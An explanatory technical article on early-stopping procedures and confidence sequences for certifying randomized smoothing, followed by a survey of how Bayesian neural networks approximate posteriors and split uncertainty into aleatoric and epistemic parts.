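A tester would like to stop sampling when the first noisy copies of an image put its vote share far above the threshold. That is safe only if the bound accounts for the stopping point's dependence on the data. Several procedures for randomized smoothing try to provide such a bound.

### Why repeated checks break an ordinary confidence interval

Suppose exactly half of all noisy copies of an image fall in the guessed class, so the image should get no certificate. A tester computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound after every draw and stops as soon as it exceeds one half. This happens if the first five draws all fall in the guessed class, or if at least seven of the first eight do. The chances of these outcomes are 3.1% and 3.5%, so either check alone would respect the 5% limit. But the tester makes both checks, and 13 of the 256 equally likely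 sequences of eight draws lead to a false certificate, which is 5.1%. After eleven draws, the chance of a false certificate is 6.3%.

The chance of a false positive keeps growing as a test is repeated. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated this effect for trials that compare two equally good treatments and repeatedly test for a difference at the 5% level.

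| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The last row holds because a running average eventually differs from the true mean by more than any fixed number of standard errors. A tester who keeps sampling until the test rejects is therefore certain to reject a true value.

One remedy is to make every check stricter. The statistician Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten checks, each at the 1.07% level, keep the overall rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He stressed that the trial plan must fix the number and timing of the checks in advance.

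The same problem also prevents a tester from taking more draws if the first 100,000 leave the bound just short of the threshold. As Voráček points out, the first interval has already used the whole error level $\alpha$, so none is left for a second test.

### Growing batches

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) plan a small number of checks and divide $\alpha$ among them. The user first chooses a target radius $r$. With four batches, the procedure runs as follows.

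1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the guess.
2. Classify a fresh batch of 100 copies. Compute a lower bound on the vote share at error level $\alpha/4$ and convert it into a radius. If the radius is at least $r$, certify the image and stop.
3. Compute an upper bound on the vote share at error level $\beta/3$. If even this bound gives a radius below $r$, abstain and stop.
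4. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh batches of 1,000, then 10,000, then 120,000 copies. Abstain if the last batch does not certify the image.

Dividing $\alpha$ by four is called a Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of the four bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, $4 \times \alpha/4 = \alpha$. The second error level, $\beta$, limits the chance of giving up on an image that a later batch could have certified, a mistake that never creates a false certificate.

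The last batch has 120,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000 because the stricter error level lowers the ceiling on the radius. When all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is $(\alpha/4)^{1/n}$. Matching the bound that 100,000 copies give at the full $\alpha = 0.001$ takes

$$n = 100{,}000\left(1 + \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 1000}\right) \approx 120{,}000.$$

Horváth and colleagues tested the procedure with $\sigma = 0.25$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows where the procedure stopped for the images, using a network with ordinary noise training.

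| Batch | Images finishing, radius 0.25 | Images finishing, radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.4% | 48.8% |
| 1,000 | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| 10,000 | 5.6% | 29.4% |
| 120,000 | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Reduction in draws compared with a fixed 100,000 | 20-fold | 6-fold |

At the smaller radius, an average image takes about 4,900 draws, and the 3% of images that reach the last batch account for about 3,600 of them. The larger radius is $3\sigma$, but even 1,000 unanimous copies certify at most $2.4\sigma$, so the first two batches can only end in an abstention and every certificate requires the third. The largest reduction in the experiments was 55-fold, for a group of ten networks that vote together.

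The procedure throws away each batch before drawing the next, although the Bonferroni correction would hold just as well if the batches overlapped. This wastes little, since the first three batches together hold only 11,100 copies. The large steps between batch sizes are a bigger problem, because an image that needs 1,500 copies gets 11,100, and the procedure always abstains on one that needs 200,000. Voráček also objects to the equal division of $\alpha$, which makes small batches less likely to succeed.

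### A sample size for each image

Sometimes the user has no target radius and wants the largest one that a reasonable number of draws can certify. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) choose the number of draws for each image so that its certified radius is only slightly smaller than the full budget would give.

1. Before certifying any image, calculate for each possible vote share the smallest number of draws that gives a radius within 0.05 of the radius from 100,000 draws. This takes less than a second and needs no network.
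2. Classify 1,000 noisy copies of the image, take the most frequent class, and compute a rough two-sided interval for its vote share.
3. Look up the number of draws for both ends of the interval and take the larger.
4. Draw the copies that are still missing and compute the usual lower bound from all of them, including the first 1,000.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the permitted loss of 0.05 equals $0.1\sigma$. An image on which 99% of the copies agree needs fewer than 10,000 draws if the vote share is known. An image on which all copies agree needs about 67,000, because its radius is always the largest that the number of draws allows, and that maximum keeps rising with more draws. This method therefore takes the most draws for the most stable images, whereas with a fixed target radius, images near the threshold need the most.

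On ImageNet, the average number of draws per image fell from 100,000 to about 33,000 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 26,000 at $\sigma = 1$. The time for 500 images at $\sigma = 1$ fell from 962 minutes to 250. When Chen and colleagues instead gave every image 26,000 draws, the average certified radius, which counts wrong answers as zero, was 0.917, compared with 0.958 for their method. On CIFAR-10, about 22,000 draws per image were enough.

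The last step is statistically flawed because it uses the first 1,000 copies twice, first to help choose the class and the number of draws, and then in a bound that assumes both were fixed beforehand. The effect is probably small when these copies are a small part of the total, but the stated error level no longer follows from the theory. Computing the bound from fresh copies alone would fix this but require 1,000 extra draws.

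### Confidence sequences from ordinary intervals

Voráček's method allows a check after every draw, with no plan for how many there will be. It replaces the single confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $I_1, I_2, \dots$ that satisfies

$$P\big(p \in I_t \text{ for all } t \ge 1\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every interval in the series contains the true value. The tester may stop at any time and for any reason, because the guarantee covers the interval at that time.

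1. Guess the class from a separate set of copies, as before, and convert $r$ into a threshold for the vote share, $\Phi(r/\sigma)$.
2. Draw another noisy copy and update the interval.
3. Certify the image if the lower end of the interval is above the threshold, and abstain if the upper end is below it. Otherwise return to step 2.

The first way to build such a sequence combines ordinary intervals with a union bound, as in the Bonferroni correction. Each interval gets its own error level $\alpha_t$, and the levels must add up to no more than $\alpha$ over an unlimited number of draws. Computing a new interval after every draw forces the levels to shrink faster than $1/t$ to keep their sum finite, which makes the later intervals much wider than necessary.

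Voráček therefore computes a new interval only after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 draws and so on. The $k$-th check gets the error level

$$\frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)} = \alpha\left(\frac1k - \frac1{k+1}\right),$$

that is, $\alpha/2$, $\alpha/6$, $\alpha/12$ and so on. In the sum, each term cancels part of the next, and the total is exactly $\alpha$. Between checks the latest interval remains in force, and it always rests on more than half of the draws taken so far. The check at 1,024 draws is the eleventh, so its error level is $\alpha/132$. If the same formula had to cover a check after every draw, the level at that point would be about $\alpha/1{,}050{,}000$. Unlike the growing batches, each new interval uses all the draws up to that point.

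Up to a constant factor, the width of the interval after $t$ draws is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln\ln t}{t}}.$$

An interval for a sample size fixed in advance has the same form without the term $\ln\ln t$. This term widens the interval so that sampling can stop at any time, but it grows extremely slowly. At 100,000 draws it is about 2.4, while $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 6.9 for $\alpha = 0.001$.

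The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate, so Voráček's method is optimal in that sense. For the union-bound version, this result covers the rate but not the constant factor, which noticeably affects the number of draws in practice. Voráček's experiments increase the sample size by 10% between checks instead of doubling it. The result also applies only to methods that use yes-or-no draws alone, so it doesn't limit methods that use other information, such as a learned predictor of the radius.

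### Confidence sequences from betting

The second construction starts from an imaginary game. Take a candidate value $p$ for the vote share. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and divides all of it between two outcomes before each draw: a fraction $\hat q$ on the guessed class and $1-\hat q$ on anything else. A correct bet on the guessed class pays $1/p$ times the stake, and a correct bet on the alternative pays $1/(1-p)$ times the stake. The bettor's wealth after $t$ draws is

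$$W_t(p) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(\frac{\hat q_i}{p}\right)^{x_i}\left(\frac{1-\hat q_i}{1-p}\right)^{1-x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if draw $i$ falls in the guessed class and 0 otherwise.

If $p$ is the true vote share, the game is fair. The expected factor for one draw is

$$p\cdot\frac{\hat q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-\hat q}{1-p} = 1,$$

whatever the bettor does. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever getting rich:

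$$P\Big(\sup_t W_t(p) \ge \tfrac1\alpha\Big) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, imagine many bettors who each stop when their wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. In a fair game, their average wealth cannot rise above 1. If more than a fraction $\alpha$ of them reached $1/\alpha$, those bettors alone would raise the average above 1.

A large fortune is therefore evidence against the candidate. The rule drops $p$ permanently once $W_t(p)$ reaches $1/\alpha$, and the remaining candidates form the confidence sequence. The probability that the rule ever drops the true value is at most $\alpha$.

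*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, simulates a similar betting test with $\alpha = 0.05$. It uses 8,000 series of 500 runs whose true success rate is exactly the value under test. Across six bet sizes, the wealth reached 20 at some point in at most 4.71% of the series.

It remains to choose the bets. A bettor who knew the true vote share $q$ would do best to stake exactly that fraction on the guessed class, because this maximizes the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. The growth per draw is then

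$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

and dividing $\ln(1/\alpha)$ by it gives a rough number of draws. For a radius of one $\sigma$ at $\alpha = 0.001$, an image with a vote share of 0.95 takes about 120 draws and an image with 0.85 takes about 24,000. A real bettor needs more because $q$ is unknown. Voráček has the bettor estimate it from the $H$ agreeing draws among the first $t$, using $\hat q = (H+\tfrac12)/(t+1)$. The plain average $H/t$ would be 0 or 1 after the first draw, and the bettor would stake everything on one outcome and soon go bankrupt.

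This short run uses $\alpha = 0.05$, so the rule drops a candidate when its wealth reaches 20. The first candidate is 0.5, which the rule must drop for any positive radius to be certified.

| Draw | Outcome | Stake on the guessed class | Wealth for $p=0.5$ | Wealth for $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agrees | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 2 | agrees | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 3 | agrees | 0.83 | 2.50 | 0.43 |
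| 4 | differs | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 5 | agrees | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 6 | agrees | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.35 |
| 7 | agrees | 0.79 | 2.06 | 0.30 |
| 8 | agrees | 0.81 | 3.35 | 0.27 |
| 9 | agrees | 0.83 | 5.59 | 0.25 |
| 10 | agrees | 0.85 | 9.50 | 0.24 |
| 11 | agrees | 0.86 | 16.40 | 0.23 |
| 12 | agrees | 0.88 | 28.70 | 0.22 |

On the second draw the bettor has 75% on the guessed class, so the wealth for $p=0.5$ grows by a factor of $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$. On the fourth draw only 12.5% is on the winning side, and the wealth falls to a quarter of its previous value. On the twelfth draw the wealth passes 20, so the rule drops 0.5 and every smaller candidate, and the lower end of the interval moves to about 0.52. The candidate 0.9 stays because it fits the draws well, so betting against it reduces the wealth.

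The tester who recomputed an ordinary 95% bound after every draw would have stopped this run at the eighth draw, with seven out of eight in agreement. A valid guarantee requires four more draws. If all later draws also agree, reaching the usual $\alpha = 0.001$ takes 19 draws in total.

The bets do not depend on $p$, so the same series of bets can be used for all of the infinitely many candidates. The logarithm of the wealth is a convex function of $p$, so it falls to a single lowest point and then rises. The remaining candidates therefore form an interval, and its two ends can be found by binary search. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same convexity to estimate unknown probabilities in models of systems that change state at random.

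Betting usually needs fewer draws than the union bound in practice, although it is slightly worse in theory. Its width contains $\ln t$ where the union bound has $\ln\ln t$, so the optimality result does not cover it.

### How many draws the procedures save

Voráček compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 1$ and repeated the experiment with a retrained network. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image is robust at a given radius.

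| Network | Procedure | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Growing batches | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| First | Union bound | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| First | Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | Growing batches | 4,150 | 2,266 | 4,760 |
| Retrained | Union bound | 2,665 | 1,674 | 3,717 |
| Retrained | Betting | 2,206 | 1,665 | 3,932 |

For the first network, betting needed 73% fewer draws than growing batches at radius 0.5 and 54% fewer at radius 2. For the retrained network, the savings were 47% and 17%. The two networks differ only in their training run, so the savings on one network are a poor guide to the savings on another.

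Most of the improvement over the standard 100,000 draws comes simply from stopping early. Sampling in growing batches already avoids at least 95% of those draws, and betting reduces the remainder by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7. Time falls by less than the number of draws. At radius 0.5 on the first network, the time per image fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds.

These numbers are low because the question has a yes-or-no answer and most images are far from the threshold. Estimating the vote share precisely takes more draws. At 99.9% confidence, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.01 took an average of 197,628 draws with the union-bound confidence sequence and 199,771 with the betting one, both about twice the standard budget, compared with 768,560 for growing batches. A width of 0.03 took only about 21,000 draws with either confidence sequence.

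Some of these draws are needed because the user is free to stop at any time. An ordinary interval of width 0.01, computed once, needs at most about 108,000 draws, so fixing the sample size is better for someone who knows beforehand that they want a precise estimate. A confidence sequence also lets the user stop once the interval is narrow enough, as Chen and colleagues wanted, and the guarantee still holds.

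### Later work and current practice

Two papers from 2025 extend the betting approach to outputs that are scores instead of votes. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies confidence sequences to the gap between the top class's score and the highest score of any other class. In *STaR-Bets*, Voráček and Orabona (2025) deal with a sample size fixed in advance, where ordinary betting gives intervals that are too wide. Their betting strategy depends on how many draws remain and how much the wealth still has to grow. For example, if one draw is left and the wealth still has to double, the best bet on a fair coin is all of it. Betting stops once the wealth reaches its target, since further bets could only lose it again. The gain is for scores, because Voráček's randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson interval is already the best possible for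 yes-or-no votes at a fixed sample size.

Randomized smoothing still mostly uses fixed numbers of draws. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives 10,000 to 100,000 per input as typical for tight bounds. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use 50 draws to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate, and consider even that too much computation. They propose a test that needs less computation but whose guarantee holds only on average over many inputs. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which certifies controllers over a series of steps, also has the user fix the sampling schedule before the first draw. Fixed numbers may remain common because many papers report certified accuracy at every radius, which a decision about a single radius does not provide.

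Recent smoothing work uses early stopping mainly as a baseline, and not always in a valid form. Park and colleagues tested two adaptive procedures on CIFAR-10 with a maximum of 10,000 draws. One resembles the method of Chen and colleagues and took 5,883 draws on average. The other, which they describe as inspired by Voráček, took 7,281. After every 1,000 draws, this second procedure uses a normal approximation to check whether more draws would change the radius much. When it stops, it reports an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound for the number of draws taken, without the confidence sequence needed to make early stopping valid. Both averages come from a comparison at an error level of 25%, so they are weak evidence of the savings at the usual 0.1%.

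Confidence sequences and betting tests have spread faster in other areas. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to decide when a language model can stop reasoning. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses e-values to monitor a control system while it runs and to test many possible safety margins at once.

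A running system can change, unlike a trained network under a fixed kind of noise. The control paper therefore guarantees only that the risk of exceeding a certified margin was low enough at some time in the past. The evidence can later reverse. In one test in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the wealth crossed the threshold on the 14th run, and then 340 failures in a row reduced it to practically nothing.

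*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) comes closest to smoothing. Its method samples answers from a language model until there is enough evidence that one answer's probability is above a threshold. It starts a separate betting game for each answer when that answer first appears, so no evidence is lost when a different answer takes the lead. The chance of ever certifying an answer whose probability is not above the threshold is at most $\alpha$. But the paper notes that the test certifies only that the answer dominates the model's output. If the model puts high probability on a wrong answer, the test quickly certifies that answer.

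## How Bayesian neural networks turn doubt about weights into varied outputs

Running one network on noisy copies of an image measures how stable its prediction is, but not whether the training data determine that prediction. Checking that requires varying the weights only among settings that fit the training data. A Bayesian neural network does this by drawing its weights from a probability distribution.

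### From a prior to a posterior

The designer first chooses a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights $w$ that does not depend on the training data. The usual choice is a normal distribution centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood $p(\mathcal D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $\mathcal D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

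$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal D)},\qquad p(\mathcal D)=\int p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The denominator, known as the evidence, makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that only three settings of the weights were possible and that the network had to judge whether a machine part is defective.

| Weights | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Probability that the new part is defective |
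|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The training data nearly rule out C but cannot decide between A and B. Ordinary training would end at A or B, depending on where it started, and would report 0.95 or 0.05 with no sign that the other answer was just as well supported. Weighting each prediction by its posterior probability gives 0.5. This weighted average is the posterior predictive mean. For a real network it is an integral, which one estimates from $T$ weight draws:

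$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y\mid x,w_t),\qquad w_t\sim p(w\mid\mathcal D).$$

The input $x$ is the same in every term. As $T$ grows, the sampling error of the average shrinks, but the spread of the individual predictions settles at a value that depends on the posterior. Only a different posterior, such as one based on more training data, would change that value.

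A posterior probability also differs in kind from a certificate's confidence level. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) explain in *VERaiPHY*, a statistics primer for physicists, that frequentist probability applies only to the outcomes of repeatable experiments, while Bayesian probability expresses a degree of belief and may differ between people with different priors. A posterior probability of 95% therefore holds only for someone who accepts the prior and the model.

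### Splitting the uncertainty into two parts

Let $p_t$ be the probability of "defective" under weight draw $t$, and $\bar p$ the average over all draws. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $\bar p$ is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and it splits exactly into two terms:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

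The aleatoric term is the average randomness that remains once the weights are known. The epistemic term is the variance of the predictions across draws of the weights, the same quantity as the variance of $\theta$ in the coin example. If the network predicts a number instead of a class, each draw gives a mean and a variance. The aleatoric term is then the average of the variances, and the epistemic term is the variance of the means.

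The other common measure uses entropy. With $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, the mutual information between the label and the weights is

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t).$$

It is the average number of bits that seeing the true label would reveal about which weights are right. Here are both measures for two inputs with the same average prediction.

| | Every draw gives 0.5 | Half give 0.05, half give 0.95 |
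|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Epistemic variance | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the draws | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

The input on which every draw gives 0.5 is like the fair coin, and the input on which the draws split is close to the trick coin. On the split input, each network makes a confident prediction but their predictions conflict, so a single label would largely settle which networks are right.

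For the split input, the draws have a standard deviation of 0.45, so the average of $T$ draws has a typical error of $0.45/\sqrt T$. Taking a hundred draws reduces that error to 0.045 but leaves the epistemic variance near 0.2025.

Such splits occur in practice. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) drew weights from a close approximation of the true posterior for CIFAR-10. For some test images, the predicted probability of the correct class ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across draws.

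The two measures do not always rank inputs in the same order. If half the draws give 0 and half give 0.1, the epistemic variance is 0.0025, the same as for draws split evenly between 0.45 and 0.55. The mutual information is 0.052 bits for the first pair and 0.007 bits for the second, because entropy changes fastest near 0 and 1. A tester who cares about rare failures may prefer mutual information, since it gives more weight to a disagreement between 0% and 10% than to one between 45% and 55%.

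Mutual information has a known weakness too. It can stay low when the draws disagree but each one is unsure, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. For example, draws of 0.3 and 0.7 favour opposite classes, yet their mutual information is only 0.12 bits. One alternative is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, over all pairs of draws. This average is 1.91 bits for the split input in the table. However, it has no upper limit, and a single draw that gives a class almost no probability can dominate the result.

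### Why the posterior has to be approximated

We can compute $p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)$ for one set of weights by running the network over the training data. The evidence is much harder to compute because it integrates this product over every possible set of weights. Even if each of a million weights could take only two values, the number of combinations would have more than 300,000 digits. The integral has a formula in some simple models, but *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) says that exact calculation is generally infeasible for modern networks because they have so many weights and are non-linear.

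All the practical methods therefore replace the posterior with something easier to sample. Most of these methods are old. David MacKay worked out a Bayesian treatment of neural networks in 1992, and Radford Neal applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to them in 1995. The main change since then has been the size of the networks.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights $w$ as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape with height $U(w)=-\log\big[p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]$, so the valleys are the regions of high posterior probability. The particle also has a momentum $r$, and its total energy is $E=U(w)+\tfrac12\|r\|^2$. One iteration runs as follows.

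1. Draw a random momentum from a standard normal distribution.
2. Let the particle slide in many small steps, updating the momentum at each step from the slope of the landscape.
3. Accept the final position as the next draw with probability $\min\big(1,\,e^{E_{\text{start}}-E_{\text{end}}}\big)$. Otherwise, count the old position again.

The evidence would add the same constant to the energy at the start and at the end, so it cancels in step 3 and its value isn't needed. If the particle moved smoothly, its energy would stay constant and the method would accept every proposal, but moving in small steps introduces errors that lead to some rejections. In a test by Izmailov and colleagues, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 12.5% when the steps became 50 times larger.

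Simpler chains take random steps instead of sliding. According to *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024), their draws tend to be highly correlated and to get stuck around one peak of the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's sliding particle moves much further between draws. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) examines the trouble this method has with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero. Izmailov and colleagues used a smoother activation, which raised the acceptance rate.

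The method makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. Its draws are correct in the limit of an infinitely long chain, but no test can prove that a finite chain has run long enough. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains from different starting points and compared the variance within each chain with the variance of all three together. The two nearly matched for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, so one chain covered almost the same range of predictions as three. For some individual weights, the two variances differed greatly. This may not matter for predictions, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs.

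They also used these draws to check how much the prior matters. On a film-review task, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%, and a wide range of prior variances worked about equally well. Earlier work had suggested that Bayesian networks perform well only with an artificially sharpened posterior, which would also narrow the spread of outputs. Izmailov and colleagues traced this apparent need for sharpening mostly to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

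Each CIFAR-10 draw took 70,248 small steps, each computed on the whole training set, so researchers use the method as a reference for judging methods that need less computation. Stochastic-gradient versions add random noise to each step. They also compute the step from a small batch of data and usually leave out the accept-or-reject step, and both of these shortcuts bias the draws.

### Fitting a simpler distribution

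Variational inference turns sampling into optimization. The designer picks a family of distributions $q(w)$ that are easy to sample, and training finds the member closest to the posterior. The objective is the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb E_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)=\log p(\mathcal D)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\big).$$

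KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The middle expression contains only quantities that one can compute or estimate. It rises when $q$ puts more probability on weights that explain the data, and falls as $q$ moves away from the prior. In the expression on the right, $\log p(\mathcal D)$ is the same for every $q$, so maximizing the bound brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

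In the mean-field version, every weight has its own normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of all the others. A draw is $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, with fresh standard normal noise $\varepsilon$ for each weight. If the prior has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the penalty for one weight is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{\sigma_0^2}-1-\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right).$$

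With $\sigma_0=1$ and $\mu=1$, the penalty is 2.31 for a weight with $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.82 for one with $\sigma=0.5$. Training settles on the smaller $\sigma$ only where the added precision improves the fit to the data. A weight that has no effect on the fit returns to the prior, where the penalty is zero.

Mean-field inference makes two strong assumptions, that the weights are independent and that their distribution has only one peak. The divergence heavily penalizes a $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so a single normal distribution usually fits one peak and misses the others. If weights near one peak predict 0.95 and weights near another predict 0.05, as weights A and B do, all the draws may come from around the same peak. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly say that variational networks systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Still, *Uncertainty-Aware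 Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compares variational networks with dropout and deep ensembles as three of the most common methods.

A recent variant lets the weight distribution depend on the input. In *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (Haq, 2026), small auxiliary networks take the input and output a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, so the sampled weights can spread more widely for unusual inputs. Haq trained models of about 1,000 parameters on the central range of simple curves and tested them outside it. On a step and a parabola, the predicted variance grew roughly in line with the squared error. On a sine wave, the variance also rose outside the training range, but the error rose much faster. The auxiliary networks were also trained only on the central range, so their standard deviations are not guaranteed to be right elsewhere.

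### Building a distribution around a trained network

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. Its weights $\hat w$ sit near a peak of the posterior, and the curvature of the peak indicates how far they could move without spoiling the fit:

$$q(w)=\mathcal N\big(\hat w,\,A^{-1}\big),\qquad A=-\nabla^2\log p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,\big|_{w=\hat w}.$$

For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. Each draw is a sample from a normal distribution with that standard deviation. This assumes that the posterior looks like one bell-shaped peak, and that its shape at the top also describes it further out.

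No retraining is necessary, but for a million weights the matrix $A$ has $10^{12}$ entries. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) lists the usual remedies, which replace $A$ with the Fisher information and then simplify that into small blocks or a low-rank matrix. The most practical version applies the approximation only to the last layer. Gillis and Trappenberg report that even this reduces overconfidence, in which an ordinary softmax score approaches 1 far from any training example. But it treats the earlier layers as certain, so if they have never learned to detect some feature, sampling the last layer's weights will not reveal the gap.

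When the last layer's weights follow a normal distribution, a formula can approximate the average prediction without sampling. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) proposes drawing samples that follow the curved shape of the posterior. In that paper, the last-layer method was more robust with sampling than with the formula, but it remained well behind the curved method.

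SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), introduced in 2019, avoids computing the curvature. Near the end of training, the weights keep changing because each update uses a different batch of data. SWAG records these weights, fits a normal distribution to the recorded values, and samples from it. This assumes that the recorded weights are spread roughly like the posterior, and it covers only one of the posterior's peaks. MultiSWAG repeats the procedure for several separately trained networks and mixes the distributions. Both methods now appear mainly as baselines for newer ones.

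### Switching parts of a network at random

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal units to zero at every step, which keeps the units from relying too much on each other. Normally one turns it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so that each run uses a different thinned-out network. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that one can interpret this as variational inference. If $M$ is the matrix of trained weights in a layer, a weight draw is

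$$W=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z),\qquad z_j\in\{0,1\}\ \text{at random},$$

and $q$ is the distribution that the random zeros produce. It remains widely used because many networks already contain dropout and a draw is just another run.

This interpretation is incomplete because the evidence lower bound contains the divergence between $q$ and the prior, which is not well defined when $q$ is discrete and the prior is continuous. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) acknowledge this problem for their closely related method in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, and a standard penalty on large weights replaces the divergence.

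The spread also depends on a setting that the designer chooses. For a single layer with output $\sum_j z_jm_jx_j$ and dropout rate $d$, the variance over draws is

$$d(1-d)\sum_j m_j^2x_j^2.$$

If the weights stay the same, raising $d$ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the variance 2.8 times as large. The formula does not include the amount of training data, which can affect the spread only through the trained weights. In a true posterior, more data directly narrows the distribution.

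In April 2026, Müller and colleagues applied the same idea to stochastic depth. Many modern networks consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input, $x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l(x_l)$. Stochastic depth multiplies each correction by a random $b_l$ that is 0 or 1, so a draw skips some blocks, and a network with $L$ such blocks contains $2^L$ subnetworks. The researchers tested the method on object detectors, which find and label the objects in a photograph. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The ranking score is higher when discarding the most uncertain detections removes more of the mistakes.

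| Detector | Method | Accuracy (mAP) | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Dropout | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | Dropout | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | Dropout | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

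Only the RT-DETRx rows compare the two methods under the same settings, and there stochastic depth ranked its mistakes better but lost some accuracy. For the other detectors, the methods switch off different layers at different rates and keep detections above different confidence thresholds. Müller and colleagues found that the threshold matters most.

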